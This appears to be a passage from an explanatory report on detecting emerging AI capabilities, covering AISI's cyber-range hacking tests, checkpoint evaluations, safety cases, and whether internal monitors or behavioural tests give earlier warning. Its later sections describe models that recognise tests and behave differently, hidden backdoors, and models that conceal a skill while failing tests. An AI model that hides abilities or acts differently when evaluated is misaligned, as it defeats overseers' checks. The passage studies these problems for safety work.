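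In reinforcement learning, as in pretraining, parts of a model may therefore improve before its behaviour does. The timing rules from pretraining would need new tests before they could be applied, because Howe's ratio comes from models that learned from a fixed kind of text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model's own attempts determine what it learns next. Induction heads and basic code-reading circuits already exist when reinforcement learning begins, so their formation can't signal what comes later.

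### A network attack in 32 steps

AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely. A full attack on one of these ranges takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, was the first to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

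The best success rate for complete attacks rose from zero to 30 percent between two models. Anyone who followed this number alone would have had no warning. The average number of steps completed would have given some warning, because the earlier model was already getting halfway.

The two measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the older model always stops after step 16, while the newer one completes the attack in three of ten attempts and stops after step 16 in the rest. Over those ten attempts, the newer model averages 20.8 steps, only 30 percent more than the older one, but the number of complete attacks rises from zero to three.

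The average number of steps completed can also be a poor guide to how close a model is to finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model that averaged 16 steps would succeed about 95 percent of the time at each step and complete the whole attack in about 22 percent of attempts. Since no model had finished before Mythos Preview, the steps are probably not equally hard, and a few of them may stop most attempts. In the exact-match case, by contrast, steady improvement in every part is enough to produce a jump.

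AISI's result could therefore mean that the newer model became slightly more reliable at everything, or that it acquired a particular skill the older one lacked. Success rates for each step would help to distinguish these explanations, especially if researchers started both models from the same point in the attack. If one step accounts for most of the difference, that step would be a sensible place to look for a circuit. If the gains are spread evenly, there may have been no sudden internal change.

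Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate, because three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The comparison uses only finished models, so it can't show whether the ability appeared suddenly during Mythos Preview's training.

### What developers do now

Leading developers rely mainly on behavioural tests. They test checkpoints during training as well as finished models, and compare the results with capability thresholds set in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Crossing one triggers stronger safeguards. The thresholds describe what a model can do, so developers can apply them without knowing how the model does it.

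Tests at checkpoints give a warning only if signs of an ability appear at least one checkpoint before it reaches a dangerous level. In the robot problems, testing every 500 steps could have found almost no success in one test and near-perfect success in the next. More frequent tests reduce this risk but cost more, particularly when each test is a long attack on a simulated network.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on safety cases for frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Companies in other industries have long made safety cases for finished systems. A safety case for training has to cover abilities that the model may acquire before the next test, so it has to include a forecast. Evidence from inside the model could support that forecast, but only if its lead times and false-alarm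 rates are known.

No leading developer appears to have announced that it uses the formation of a circuit as a trigger for tests, safeguards or a pause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI come closest by proposing interpretability audits as an early-warning system for misbehaviour, but they would look for features linked to harmful personas rather than the formation of a circuit.

### Internal monitors or behavioural tests

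One argument for internal monitoring is that behavioural testing has limits. A behavioural test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Barez and colleagues argue that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against this kind of deception. Internal measurements don't depend on the model showing what it can do. They can also take less work, because a monitor like that of Nghiem and colleagues reads the model's internal vectors and doesn't have to collect and grade answers at every checkpoint.

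A monitor can be useful without being right every time. It could run continuously and trigger expensive behavioural tests when it detects a change, so a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary test. It also doesn't need to capture a complete circuit, since seven rough directions were enough to detect emergent misalignment. Deciding when to test is a more modest goal than predicting when a new capability will appear, and the existing evidence supports it better.

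Supporters of behavioural tests can reply that these measure the danger itself. Internal monitors need to be calibrated against behavioural results, which don't exist for a capability that no model has yet shown. Finer behavioural measures already reveal much of the progress that a pass-or-fail test hides, as the average number of steps did on AISI's range. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues has predicted when larger models' benchmark performance would begin to improve, without any circuit analysis. Barez and colleagues favour research on internal mechanisms, but they say it's unclear whether current methods are suitable for the most serious failures, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

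For hacking, the case for behavioural tests is currently stronger than the case for monitoring a model's internals. Developers can divide an attack into steps, give partial credit and repeat the test thousands of times, while nobody has identified an internal component to watch. The two approaches are more evenly matched for misalignment, where researchers can measure an internal change, though it usually appears no earlier than the behaviour.

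Internal monitoring could help most when a model conceals an ability, but researchers have hardly tested it in such cases. Nghiem and colleagues left hidden backdoors and models that recognise tests to future work. A suitable experiment would train some models to acquire a skill while failing ordinary tests of it, and would include others that never acquire it. Researchers who don't know which models are which could then compare internal monitoring with ordinary tests, measuring how early each detects the skill and how often each raises a false alarm. If the internal monitor detected the hidden skill first, without raising alarms in models that lack it, developers would have a good reason to add the monitor to their tests.
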